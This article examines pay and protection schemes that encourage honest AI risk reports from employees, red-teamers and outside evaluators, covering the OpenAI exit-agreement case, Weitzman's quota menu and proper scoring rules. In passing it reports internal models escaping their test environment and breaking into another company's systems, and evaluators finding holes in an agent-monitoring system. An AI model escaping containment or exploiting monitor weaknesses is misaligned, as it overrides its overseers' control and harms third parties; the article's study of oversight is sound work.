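# Incentive designs for honest risk reporting by people closest to frontier AI deployment

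## Who reports AI risks and why their reports can be bent

An incentive design for risk reporting is a set of rules about pay, protection and appointment that gives the people who know most about a danger good reason to report it honestly. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. They particularly need such rules because a few insiders usually learn first that a model is dangerous, and the developer often controls those insiders' pay, access and what they may disclose. Economists have studied similar situations in sales, auditing, finance and aviation for decades, and most of the evidence about what works comes from those fields.

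### The OpenAI equity case

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, where he had spent two years as a governance researcher forecasting AI progress. OpenAI's standard exit paperwork included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, and departing staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He valued his equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. In a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo guessed that it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He added that he was still bound by confidentiality terms from the day he joined.

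The news site Vox published the exit terms in May 2024. OpenAI then told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, and it dropped the clause from its standard paperwork. By the company's account, Kokotajlo risked the money but did not lose it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the clause. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it.

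Few people had refused to sign before him. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the same weeks, estimates that over 500 former employees may have signed. The agreement also forbade them to disclose that it existed, so outsiders could easily assume they were silent because they had no complaints.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies have much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but only weak obligations to share it. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent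 body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

### Three groups of reporters

Below, a reporter is anyone with inside knowledge who volunteers a risk report or is asked for one. Employees who test and deploy models have the widest view, and they know whether a written safety procedure was actually followed. Kokotajlo, for example, told the New York Times that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models before release. He said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing when it found out. Microsoft disputed this and said the tests had used no OpenAI model. No outsider could have settled the matter from public information. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues more broadly that insiders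 may be the only source on whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments, and on dangers that arise while a model is still in internal use.

Contract red-teamers, whom a developer hires to find a model's dangerous behaviour by attacking it, see more of the model's failures but less of the company. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages. They had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months before release, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A red-teamer may be the only person who knows that a particular attack works in a particular language, since managers see a summary and a regulator may see the finished product.

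Outside evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which charges for its evaluations. They have mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves them poorly placed to judge risks that depend on how a developer uses and monitors its models internally. The paper describes a newer arrangement in which evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped their test environment and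 broken into systems at the company Hugging Face, but the evaluators could not query the model involved.

Reports from all three groups inform decisions at several levels, the most important being whether and when to release a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as one input to that choice. It also reports that before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, assessors reviewed its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and the company revised the final procedure in response to their comments. Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to government if that fails. Legislators have also begun to build on such reports. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every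 year to audit their compliance with it.

### Pressures to report too little

Equity can discourage employees from reporting risks well before they resign. Many leading developers pay a large part of compensation in shares that have no open market, so employees depend on company-run sales to cash out. Sayidali and colleagues regard this as an unusual source of leverage, since the company can attach conditions to the sale. Even if the company makes no threat, a warning that delays a launch costs the employee money if the launch would raise the value of their shares.

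Launch deadlines can limit the testing that risk reports are based on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. AIWI has collected anonymous press accounts, including one from April 2025 in which insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. A sincere report may still leave out most of the risk if it is written after only a few days of testing.

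The main pressure on outside evaluators is their wish to be given access again. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part on terms that let any of them withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR writes that its need for good working relationships shaped those terms, made it slower to contest redactions, and in some cases led it to leave out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. METR faces this pressure even though it takes no money from AI companies, only free model access. Apollo Research charges its clients. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), they pay a market rate, the fee never depends on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a client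 step aside. OpenAI likewise states that it makes no payment contingent on an assessment's findings. Such rules don't remove the influence of hoping for another contract, a worry that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) connects with well-known conflicts of interest in financial auditing.

Companies can retaliate against critics by firing them. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch, though the two sides dispute the reason. Beth Barnes, who led research at METR, listed some subtler forms of retaliation in a comment on the LessWrong post about the exit agreements: a company may become less keen to collaborate, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Developers can also revoke red-teamers' access.

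Barnes ranked confidentiality agreements among the strongest forces against criticism, and thought them more important than the non-disparagement clause that had caused the scandal. She reasoned that a confidentiality agreement already covers anything a person saw inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause only adds a restriction on criticism based on public facts. OpenAI's published sample contract terms support her view. They require outside testers to submit any publication for written approval, and they define confidential information to include the testers' own work. Evaluators add their own restrictions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and that they discuss it under a codename. These agreements generally allow people to report only to the developer, so they limit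 who else hears a report more than they distort what the company is told.

### Pressures to report too much

Other pressures lead testers to overstate risk. Investigators will ask who approved a model that caused harm, but when a warning delays a safe model, it is hard to show that the model would have caused none. A tester who thinks only of avoiding blame will therefore round every risk estimate up.

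Payment per finding has a similar effect on the number of reports. A red-teamer who earns a fee for each flaw can earn more by splitting one flaw into three or presenting a trivial one as serious. Developers who offer bounties (payments for confirmed flaws) write their conditions with this in mind. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty programme requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to succeed at least half the time, and some other categories of report must show plausible and material harm.

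Budgets and reputations can also grow with the perceived danger. A safety team that finds little has a weak case for more staff, and an evaluator gets more attention for an alarming result than for a dull one. Critics have similarly accused effective altruism, a movement to which some of the former OpenAI employees had ties, of promoting doomsday scenarios.

These arguments all rest on people's motives. The public record contains many accounts of AI companies suppressing warnings and few of insiders exaggerating them, but that is weak evidence that suppression is more common. AIWI's collection of 22 cases, for instance, consists of people who raised concerns, and a manager who shelved a product over an exaggerated warning has no obvious reason to tell a journalist.

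### A red-team lead with $50,000 at stake

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on a fixed date. Its red-team lead believes there is a 20% chance of a severe incident within 90 days of release. The developer will release the model only if the lead reports a chance below 10%. An on-time release is worth $50,000 to the lead.

If the lead reports 20%, the release stops and the $50,000 is gone. If the lead reports 9%, the release goes ahead. A lead who cares only about the money reports 9%. Now suppose that an incident would also cost the lead something personally, in blame, career damage and bad conscience, and call that cost C. With a true chance p of an incident, a release is worth

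50,000 − p × C

dollars to the lead. At p = 20% the lead still prefers release as long as C is below $250,000. At C = $500,000 the lead's break-even point is exactly 10%, the same as the developer's, and there is no reason to shade the number. At C = $1 million it falls to 5%, so a lead who believed the risk was 7% would want to stop the release and would report 10% or more. The same person can under-report or over-report depending on a cost that the developer cannot observe.

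An honest forecast of a 20% risk stops the release, so the 90-day forecast period never begins and nobody learns whether the forecast was accurate.

### What makes an honest report the best choice

Economists would call the lead's 20% *private information* because it bears on the decision and the person deciding cannot see it. A payment rule is *incentive-compatible* if an honest report gives the reporter the highest expected payoff. The developer's arrangement is not incentive-compatible for a lead who cares only about money, because the expected payoff from an honest report is $50,000 lower than from the most profitable dishonest one.

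A developer looking for a better rule could use interviews, appeals, menus of contracts or several rounds of questions, but a theorem from the 1970s, the *revelation principle*, narrows the search. It applies to any procedure in which each reporter answers in the way that suits them best. The designer can instead ask reporters what they believe, and promise to give, on their behalf, the answers a person with that belief would have given in the original procedure. Lying then gains a reporter nothing, because the designer would give answers that suit someone with a different belief. An incentive-compatible procedure can therefore achieve whatever the original could.

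The theorem applies only if the designer can commit to the rule in advance. A developer that might override its own 10% threshold when a competitor launches has not made that commitment. Honesty may also be expensive, because someone has to make the honest report at least as attractive to the lead as the lie, either by rewarding honesty or by removing the $50,000.

Economists call a report cheap talk if nobody pays for it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who advises a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. It proves that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value, never the exact value. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two parties' preferences are. According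 to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the parties have common interests, and the advice is worthless when their interests are directly opposed.

The standard example shows how quickly reports lose detail. The risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer wants safeguards whose strength matches it. The reporter wants safeguards weaker by an amount b, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the safeguards' strength and its ideal. At the border between two intervals, the reporter must be indifferent between the developer's two responses, so each interval is longer by 4b than the one above it. The number of intervals N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

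| Gap in preferences (b) | Most intervals | What the reporter can credibly convey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | the exact risk |
| 0.02 | 5 | below 36%, 36–64%, 64–84%, 84–96%, or above 96% |
| 0.10 | 2 | below 70%, or above 70% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | nothing |

The intervals are widest at the low end because this reporter is tempted to give low numbers. Even with a gap of 0.02, "low risk" covers everything up to 36%, a range that easily includes a 10% release threshold. The exact figures assume that every level of risk is equally likely, which no developer would believe. Reports from the red-team lead who cares only about money are less informative than those in any row with a small gap. That lead wants the release whatever the risk and would always report 9%, so a developer who understood this would learn nothing from the number.

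### Forecasts and findings

Cheap talk is a better description of forecasts than of findings, which other people can check by, for example, rerunning an attack or reading a log. A *forecast* is a statement of how likely or how large a harm is, such as the lead's 20%, or Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate of a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. A *finding* is a specific flaw, incident or breach, such as the holes METR found in Anthropic's monitoring.

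In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik divides most earlier theory into models where people can withhold information but cannot fake it, and models where they can say anything without a direct penalty. Kartik treats these as the ends of a continuum, and AI risk reports fall at different points along it. For example, a claim that a model "could help build a weapon" may rest partly on a log that anyone can inspect and partly on a judgment that can't be inspected.

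When evidence can't be faked, a listener who knows that a reporter has some should read silence as bad news, so even a reporter with mildly bad news should do better by disclosing it. This reasoning fails when the listener can't tell whether there is anything to disclose, which is the normal situation with an undiscovered flaw. It also failed under OpenAI's exit agreements, which gave former employees another reason to stay silent and kept that reason hidden. An incentive design therefore has to get people to look for flaws and disclose what they find, and to get forecasters to report what they actually believe.

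Six designs aim to make risk reports more honest. In the first, a developer offers a quota menu, in which reporters choose their own target and receive a bonus that depends on both the target and the result. The second pays forecasters under a proper scoring rule, which maximizes their expected pay when they state the probability they really believe. The third, peer prediction, pays reporters according to how their answers relate to other people's, so the truth doesn't have to be known first. The fourth pays for findings once someone has confirmed them, through bounties from a developer or whistleblower awards from a public authority. The fifth would offer no payment and instead protect people who speak up by restricting retaliation and gag clauses. The sixth would rely on evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays.

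## The case for bonuses tied to one's own forecast

People who earn a bonus for beating a target want a low target. Managers have to ask them what they can achieve, because nobody else knows, so they profit by giving a number they can comfortably beat. A quota menu, which lets people choose their own target, weakens this motive because they earn more for choosing an ambitious one but lose money if they miss it. The Soviet Union introduced such a scheme for its state enterprises in 1971, and IBM used a similar one for its sales staff in Brazil.

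### How quotas reward understatement

A sales vice-president at a large beverage company once predicted far less demand than there was, so that he could easily exceed his forecast. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season. Jensen tells this story in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) to show that the damage goes beyond an undeserved bonus, because other people plan around the false forecast.

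Weitzman argues in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) that paying for results without setting a target works only where nobody needs to know the result in advance. Factories that supply one another do need to know, since a shortage of parts can be a disaster and a surplus is practically worthless. An AI developer is in a similar position. It wants to know how many serious incidents a model will cause before it decides on safeguards and on how many people should be on call.

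A quota on incidents would bias reports upwards. A deployment team that earns a bonus for staying under a limit will exaggerate how many incidents it expects in order to get a higher limit. Like the vice-president, the team wants an easy target, but here the easy target is a large number.

### The Soviet scheme

Weitzman models the reform in three stages. Planners first give an enterprise a tentative target t, a tentative bonus B for meeting it, and three coefficients, α, β and γ. The enterprise then chooses its own target c, which may be higher or lower than t. Each unit by which it raises the target adds β to the planned bonus. At the end of the period the enterprise has produced y units and receives

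B + β(c − t) + α(y − c) if it met its own target, or

B + β(c − t) − γ(c − y) if it fell short.

The coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. The enterprise earns β for each unit it promised and delivered, but only α for each unit it delivered without promising, so promising too little lowers its bonus. Promising too much also lowers the bonus, because each promised unit it fails to deliver costs γ, more than the β earned by promising it. An enterprise that knows exactly what it can produce therefore gets the largest bonus by promising that amount.

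Usually it doesn't know exactly. Suppose it considers raising its target by one unit, and let P be the probability that it will meet the target. If it does, a unit that would have earned α as a surplus now earns β, a gain of β − α. If it falls short, it gains β from the higher promise but pays γ for the extra shortfall, a loss of γ − β. Raising the target is worthwhile until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

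P(β − α) = (1 − P)(γ − β)

Solving for P gives Weitzman's result:

P = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

The enterprise therefore chooses the target it expects to meet with probability P. The planners set the coefficients according to how cautious a target they want, without needing to know what the enterprise can produce. Soviet rules required γ to be at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it. If both gaps are exactly 30%, P is one half, and the enterprise chooses a target it is as likely to miss as to meet.

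The tentative target t does not appear in the result, so it has no effect on which target the enterprise chooses. It does affect pay, because lowering t by one unit raises the enterprise's pay by β. If the planners set t by asking the enterprise what it can do, the enterprise again has a reason to understate, one stage earlier.

The formula also assumes that people care only about the average bonus. Weitzman shows that people who dislike risk choose a safer target, which they meet with probability at least (γ − β)/(γ − α). If staff can make up a missing unit through extra work that costs them less than γ, they will do the work, and its cost replaces γ in the formula.

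Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but reserved judgement on how it would work in practice. The reform was still being phased in, and there were scattered reports of enterprises having trouble understanding it. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that a government could write such a rule for a whole economy, but it offers hardly any that the rule made forecasts more honest.

### IBM Brazil and the menu of linear contracts

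In 1978 Gonik described a very similar bonus in the *Harvard Business Review*. Each salesperson at IBM's Brazilian operations forecast the sales in their territory, and their pay depended on both the forecast and the actual sales. They earned the most for a given level of sales if they had forecast it exactly, and selling more raised their pay whatever the forecast. Gonik reported that the scheme worked well, but he was judging his own design.

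Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, compares this bonus with a *menu of linear contracts*. Each contract on the menu has a fixed salary and a constant commission rate. A salesperson who expects a good market picks a high commission with a low salary, and one who expects a bad market picks the reverse, so the company can infer from the choice what the salesperson expects.

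Chen calculated the best version of each scheme in 81 invented examples. In each, one salesperson knew whether the market was good or bad, and the company had to decide how much to produce before it saw the sales. Gonik's scheme earned the company an average of 3.97% more profit than a single linear contract, under which the company learned nothing about the market. The menu of linear contracts earned 4.27% more than Gonik's scheme.

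Chen suggests that the menu does better than Gonik's scheme because it lets effort vary with the market. Under Gonik's scheme, the salesperson works equally hard in good and bad markets. The menu's contract for a bad market pays a lower commission. The salesperson therefore works less when the market is bad, but the contract is also less attractive to someone who knows the market is good and would otherwise collect commission on easy sales. The company can then pay that person less.

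In Chen's model both schemes reveal the true state of the market, so the 4.27% measures how much the information and effort cost, not which scheme makes people more honest. An AI developer that mainly wants an accurate forecast has less reason to care about that figure. Chen also points out that Gonik's scheme stays simpler as a company grows, because each new sales territory adds only one number, whereas a menu of linear contracts needs two numbers for every possible market condition in that territory. A developer that wanted separate forecasts for cyberattacks, privacy leaks and dangerous medical advice would face the same choice.

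### A bonus for forecasting AI incidents

Weitzman notes that, with a change of sign, the scheme also works for quantities people want to keep low, such as the cost of building an experimental nuclear reactor. The same change adapts it to AI incidents.

Suppose a developer sets a tentative count of 10 serious incidents for the next quarter and a base bonus of $20,000. The deployment team then names its own count. Each incident below 10 that it promises adds $1,000 (β). At the end of the quarter, the team receives another $500 (α) for each incident by which the actual count is lower than its forecast, and loses $5,500 (γ) for each incident by which the actual count is higher. The probability in Weitzman's formula is then

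(5,500 − 1,000) / (5,500 − 500) = 90%

so the team does best by naming the lowest count that it expects not to exceed with at least 90% probability.

| Forecast | Bonus if 4 incidents occur | Bonus if 6 occur | Bonus if 8 occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $26,000 | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| 6 | $25,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 |
| 8 | $24,000 | $23,000 | $22,000 |

In each column, the exact forecast earns the largest bonus. A team that forecasts 6 incidents receives $25,000 if 4 occur, but would have received $26,000 for forecasting 4. If 8 occur, it receives $13,000 instead of the $22,000 it would have received for forecasting 8. These amounts are still smaller than the $50,000 that the red-team lead in the earlier example would gain from an on-time release.

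According to Weitzman, the planner should set the coefficients in proportion to the value of each kind of unit. The figures here would suit a developer for which an unexpected incident does eleven times as much harm as unexpectedly avoiding one does good. That might be reasonable if no one is on call to handle an unexpected incident.

Severe incidents are harder to forecast in this way because they are rare. If the chance of even one is below 10%, the team's best forecast is zero, whether the chance is 9% or 0.01%. That is enough for the developer in the earlier example, which only wants to know whether the risk is below 10%. To learn whether it is below 0.1%, the developer must make γ − β at least 999 times as large as β − α. If it kept the $500 difference between β and α, each unexpected incident would cost the team about $500,000. It could scale down all the amounts instead, but then the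 team would lose almost nothing by forecasting too many incidents.

### Why someone else should count the incidents

A little algebra shows what the team is really paid for. Call its forecast f and the actual number of incidents n. Promising f incidents adds 1,000(10 − f) to the bonus, which is the same as 1,000(10 − n) + 1,000(n − f). Combining the last term with the $500 reward and the $5,500 penalty gives

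bonus = 20,000 + 1,000(10 − n) − 500 × (incidents below the forecast) − 4,500 × (incidents above the forecast)

For a forecast of 6 and 8 actual incidents, this comes to 20,000 + 2,000 − 9,000 = $13,000, as in the table.

The term 1,000(10 − n) is a *piece rate*, a fixed payment for each incident that does not happen, and it doesn't depend on the forecast. The last two terms penalize bad forecasts, and only they give the team a reason to report its 90% count. Statisticians call such a number a quantile, and the penalty is an example of a proper scoring rule.

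The piece rate gives the team a reason to prevent incidents, but it also rewards hiding them. In the formula, hiding an incident has the same effect as preventing one through extra effort. Suppose each hidden incident costs the team the equivalent of $2,000 in bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. The team will then hide every incident above its forecast rather than lose $5,500. It can also forecast lower, at a level that covers the true count only two thirds of the time, because (2,000 − 1,000)/(2,000 − 500) = 2/3. If hiding an incident costs less than $1,000, the team does best by forecasting zero and hiding everything, and the developer would pay it $30,000 for an apparently perfect forecast.

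Without the piece rate, a forecast of zero with no recorded incidents pays $20,000, the same as a forecast of six with six recorded incidents, so a team no longer earns extra by planning to hide everything. But a team that has forecast six still saves $4,500 by hiding a seventh incident, and if only five occur, it can gain $500 by inventing a sixth. Because these incentives to cheat remain, it is safer to have someone outside the team keep the count, such as a separate group that reads user complaints and system logs.

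The right choice depends on the reporter's job. Deployment staff can prevent incidents, so a developer may want to keep their piece rate and have another group count the incidents. Red-teamers and outside evaluators mostly can't prevent incidents once a model is in use, so paying them for a low count would motivate little prevention and would give them a reason to overlook problems.

### Forecast penalties at a drug company and in the laboratory

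The best evidence that such penalties improve forecasts comes from research on drug sales. *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017) studied a large European pharmaceutical company whose product managers forecast demand three months ahead. For four example products over 48 months, the forecasts were on average 16.2% too high. The managers earned bonuses for sales, and they expected that if they forecast high, the factories would make more and their products would not run out. Like the red-team lead, they stood to gain from the decision their forecast influenced.

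In 2010 one of the company's national sales units added a target for forecast accuracy to the managers' bonuses. For a typical product manager, the target was worth about 0.7% of annual salary (6% of a bonus equal to 12% of salary). Forecast accuracy for products sold without a prescription still rose from 55.2% in the year before the announcement to 62.6% in the year after the change, and the share of those forecasts that were too high fell from 68.6% to 55.4%. Accuracy for prescription medicines rose less, from 71.0% to 72.2%.

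The company had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Money probably wasn't the only cause. Accuracy for the non-prescription products had already reached 59.4% in the six months after the announcement but before the new bonuses began, although seasonal effects may have distorted that figure. One head of product management thought the crucial change was that managers now had to discuss their forecasts with their boss. An AI developer might get some of the same benefit by writing down its staff's forecasts and going over the results with them.

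Scheele then tested the idea on 64 students in a laboratory. Half played salespeople and half production planners. In each round a salesperson privately saw the expected demand, usually around 100 units, and sent the planner a forecast. The planner decided how much to produce, and actual demand then varied randomly around the figure the salesperson had seen. Salespeople earned a bonus for each unit sold, so they wanted the planner to produce a lot. Under most of the payment rules they also lost money when their forecast differed from actual demand.

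| Bonus per unit sold | Penalty per unit forecast too high | Penalty per unit forecast too low | Predicted exaggeration (units) | Actual average exaggeration (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | no reliable forecast | 40.7 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 | no reliable forecast | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 38.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 15.7 | −8.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −16.7 |
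| 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 | −14.8 |

The predictions assume that people care only about their expected earnings, but the students were much more honest than predicted. With no penalty, they exaggerated by 40.7 units, but their forecasts still rose and fell with the true demand. With equal penalties of 10, the exaggeration was only 3.9 units. The bonus per unit sold was also lower, at 10 instead of 16, so the drop can't all be attributed to the penalties.

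Two of the rules should have made selfish people tell the truth, but under them the students forecast about 15 to 17 units too low. Scheele estimates that the students weighed a forecasting penalty about 3.6 times as heavily as a sales bonus of the same size, and that they also disliked lying. A developer that took its coefficients straight from a formula could also get biased reports. Staff who dread the $5,500 penalty more than they value an equal reward would name a higher count than their true 90% figure, and the developer would think the model is more dangerous than the staff believe it is.

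In the journal version of this work, Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker (2018) used the estimates to design new payment rules and confirmed the approach with a new group of students. The University of Cologne, in its summary, concludes that companies get the best results by penalising high forecasts more than low ones. In the main experiment, though, this held only when the penalties differed slightly, at 6 for high forecasts and 4 for low ones. Larger differences made people forecast too low.

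These results carry over best to routine incidents in a model already in use. The drug company's managers forecast dozens of products every month and soon found out how wrong they had been. The students also learned the actual demand in every round, even when the planner had produced too little to meet it. A red-team lead whose forecast stops a release never learns how accurate it was, so there is no measured error to penalize.

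### When good results raise the next target

The Soviet scheme dealt with a single period, but planners also tended to base next year's target on this year's results. Weitzman calls this the ratchet principle, and it gives people a reason to hold back. In the AI example, a team that forecasts 10 incidents and has 10 earns $20,000. If it learns to prevent six of them and correctly forecasts 4, it earns $26,000. Suppose the developer then lowers the tentative count to 4. The team now earns $20,000 in every later quarter in which it keeps incidents at 4, so it has received an extra $6,000 only once for an improvement it must keep working to maintain. It may prefer to improve slowly, or to forecast 8 when it expects 4.

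Soviet planners responded by fixing each year's figures at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman thought this would greatly reduce the problem but not remove it, and noted that the authorities had adjusted earlier schemes when some enterprises earned far more than others. Jensen also recommends setting bonus terms for several years in advance, using a formula that ignores the person's own results. AI developers replace their models too often for a five-year baseline to be very useful. They could instead tie the tentative count to things the team doesn't control, such as the number of users or the incident rate of similar products.

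Jensen would go further and remove targets from pay and promotion altogether. If pay rises in a straight line with results, the target doesn't affect pay, so nobody gains by lying about it. Jensen believes companies could raise productivity by 50 to 100% where they stopped this kind of gaming, but the estimate rests mainly on one 1952 study of a machine shop.

The more useful part of the argument concerns kinks, the points at which the reward for one more unit suddenly changes. Jensen describes managers at a heavy-equipment maker who shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them there at extra cost, to book the sales in time for their bonuses. The incident bonus has a kink at the forecast. A team that has forecast six incidents and sees a seventh in the last week of the quarter saves $5,500 by recording it a week late. If the next quarter is quiet, the late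 entry costs the team only $500.

Straight-line pay would remove this temptation, but it would also remove any financial reason to forecast carefully. Chen's menu of linear contracts avoids both problems. The developer could offer the team a choice between $30,000 minus $1,500 per incident and $22,000 minus $500 per incident. The two contracts pay the same at 8 incidents, so a team that wants the highest average pay picks the first if it expects fewer than 8, and the developer can infer this from its choice. Offering more contracts would reveal the team's forecast more precisely. Once the team has chosen, each incident reduces its pay by the same amount, so it gains nothing by moving one into the next quarter under the same contract. It would still gain up to $1,500 by hiding an incident, so someone outside the team has to count them.

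People can be tempted to lie about meeting a target even when they aren't paid for meeting it. Jensen cites a laboratory study by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, in which people reported their own performance after working towards a goal. Among those who had just missed it, 48% of reports were false when reaching the goal earned money and 34.8% when it earned nothing. When people had only been asked to do their best, 14.8% of reports in similar circumstances were false. A developer that stops tying bonuses to forecasts but still praises teams for meeting them should expect some false reporting.

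## The case for paying forecasters by accuracy

For rare, severe incidents, the best forecast under a quota menu is usually zero, which reveals little about the risk. A developer that wants the probability itself can ask for it and pay for accuracy. The forecaster states a probability, and a formula both sides agreed on beforehand sets the payment based on the forecast and whether the event happens. The formula should be a *proper scoring rule*, a kind that meteorologists have developed since the 1950s to encourage honest forecasts and compare forecasters.

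### Why honesty earns the most

Call the reported probability y, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. As Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, define it, a rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is p has a higher expected score from reporting p than from reporting any other number. Infinitely many formulas meet this condition. The two best known are

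quadratic (or Brier) score = 1 − (y − x)²

logarithmic score = ln y if the event happens, or ln(1 − y) if it doesn't

The proof for the quadratic rule takes a few lines. A forecaster who believes p expects to lose (1 − y)² with probability p, and y² with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The term (y − p)² is zero for an honest report and positive for any other, so honesty minimizes expected loss.

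Suppose the developer pays its red-team lead $10,000 times the quadratic score, and the lead again believes there is a 20% chance of a severe incident within 90 days. Assume for now that the lead gains nothing from the release, and that the developer will release the model whatever the lead reports, so there will be an outcome to score.

| Reported chance | Payment if an incident occurs | Payment if none occurs | Average payment at a true belief of 20% |
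|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $1,719 | $9,919 | $8,279 |
| 20% | $3,600 | $9,600 | $8,400 |
| 50% | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |

Reporting 9% costs the lead only $121 on average. Smaller lies cost very little, because the loss grows with the square of the error. A lead who believed the risk was 7% and reported 12% would lose an average of $25, but the report would cross the developer's 10% threshold and stop a release that depended on it. Even a modest stake in the decision could outweigh these losses.

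The logarithmic rule penalizes lies about small probabilities more heavily. Reporting a 1% risk as 0.01% costs the forecaster about $1 on average under the quadratic rule above, but about $362 under a logarithmic rule that also pays $10,000 per point. But if an incident followed a forecast of 0.01%, the logarithmic rule would deduct about $92,000, and if it followed a forecast of zero, the deduction would be infinite. An employer could hardly collect either amount, so it would have to set a minimum permitted forecast.

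### Risk aversion and understanding

The proof assumes that people care only about their average payment. In the table, an honest lead receives either $3,600 or $9,600, and a lead who dislikes that uncertainty can narrow the gap by reporting a number closer to 50%. If the lead had no other money and valued each payment by its square root, a common model of risk aversion, a lead who believed 20% would do best to report about 26%.

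Economists' remedy for risk aversion is the *binarized scoring rule*, under which the developer offers a fixed prize and the forecaster's score determines the chance of winning it. A lead who believes the probability is 20% and reports it has an 84% chance of winning, and no other report gives a higher chance. Anyone who prefers winning to losing should therefore report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

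People don't always behave this way. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) showed this in an experiment with students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters told the students the chance that a red urn had been selected instead of a blue one, such as 2 in 10, and then asked them to state that chance. The honest answer was the number they had just heard. All the students learned that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning an $8 prize, but only some also saw the exact odds of winning for each possible report.

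| | With the exact odds | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, all rounds | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports when the true chance was not 50% | 52.8% | 20.3% |
| Reports that moved from such a chance towards 50% | 28.3% | 5.8% |
| Students who reported honestly in every round | 15% | 50% |

Each group had about 60 students. When students were given the exact odds, their false reports missed the true chance by an average of 17 percentage points, so most were not small slips. Students in another group started without the odds but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

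The odds help explain why reports drift towards the middle. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance, but reports 70%, raises the chance of winning the prize from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if it is red. This looks like a good trade, although it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the choice, since the students' attitudes to risk did not predict who made false reports. Danz and colleagues also tested the ordinary quadratic rule, and giving participants the details again raised the rate of false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2%.

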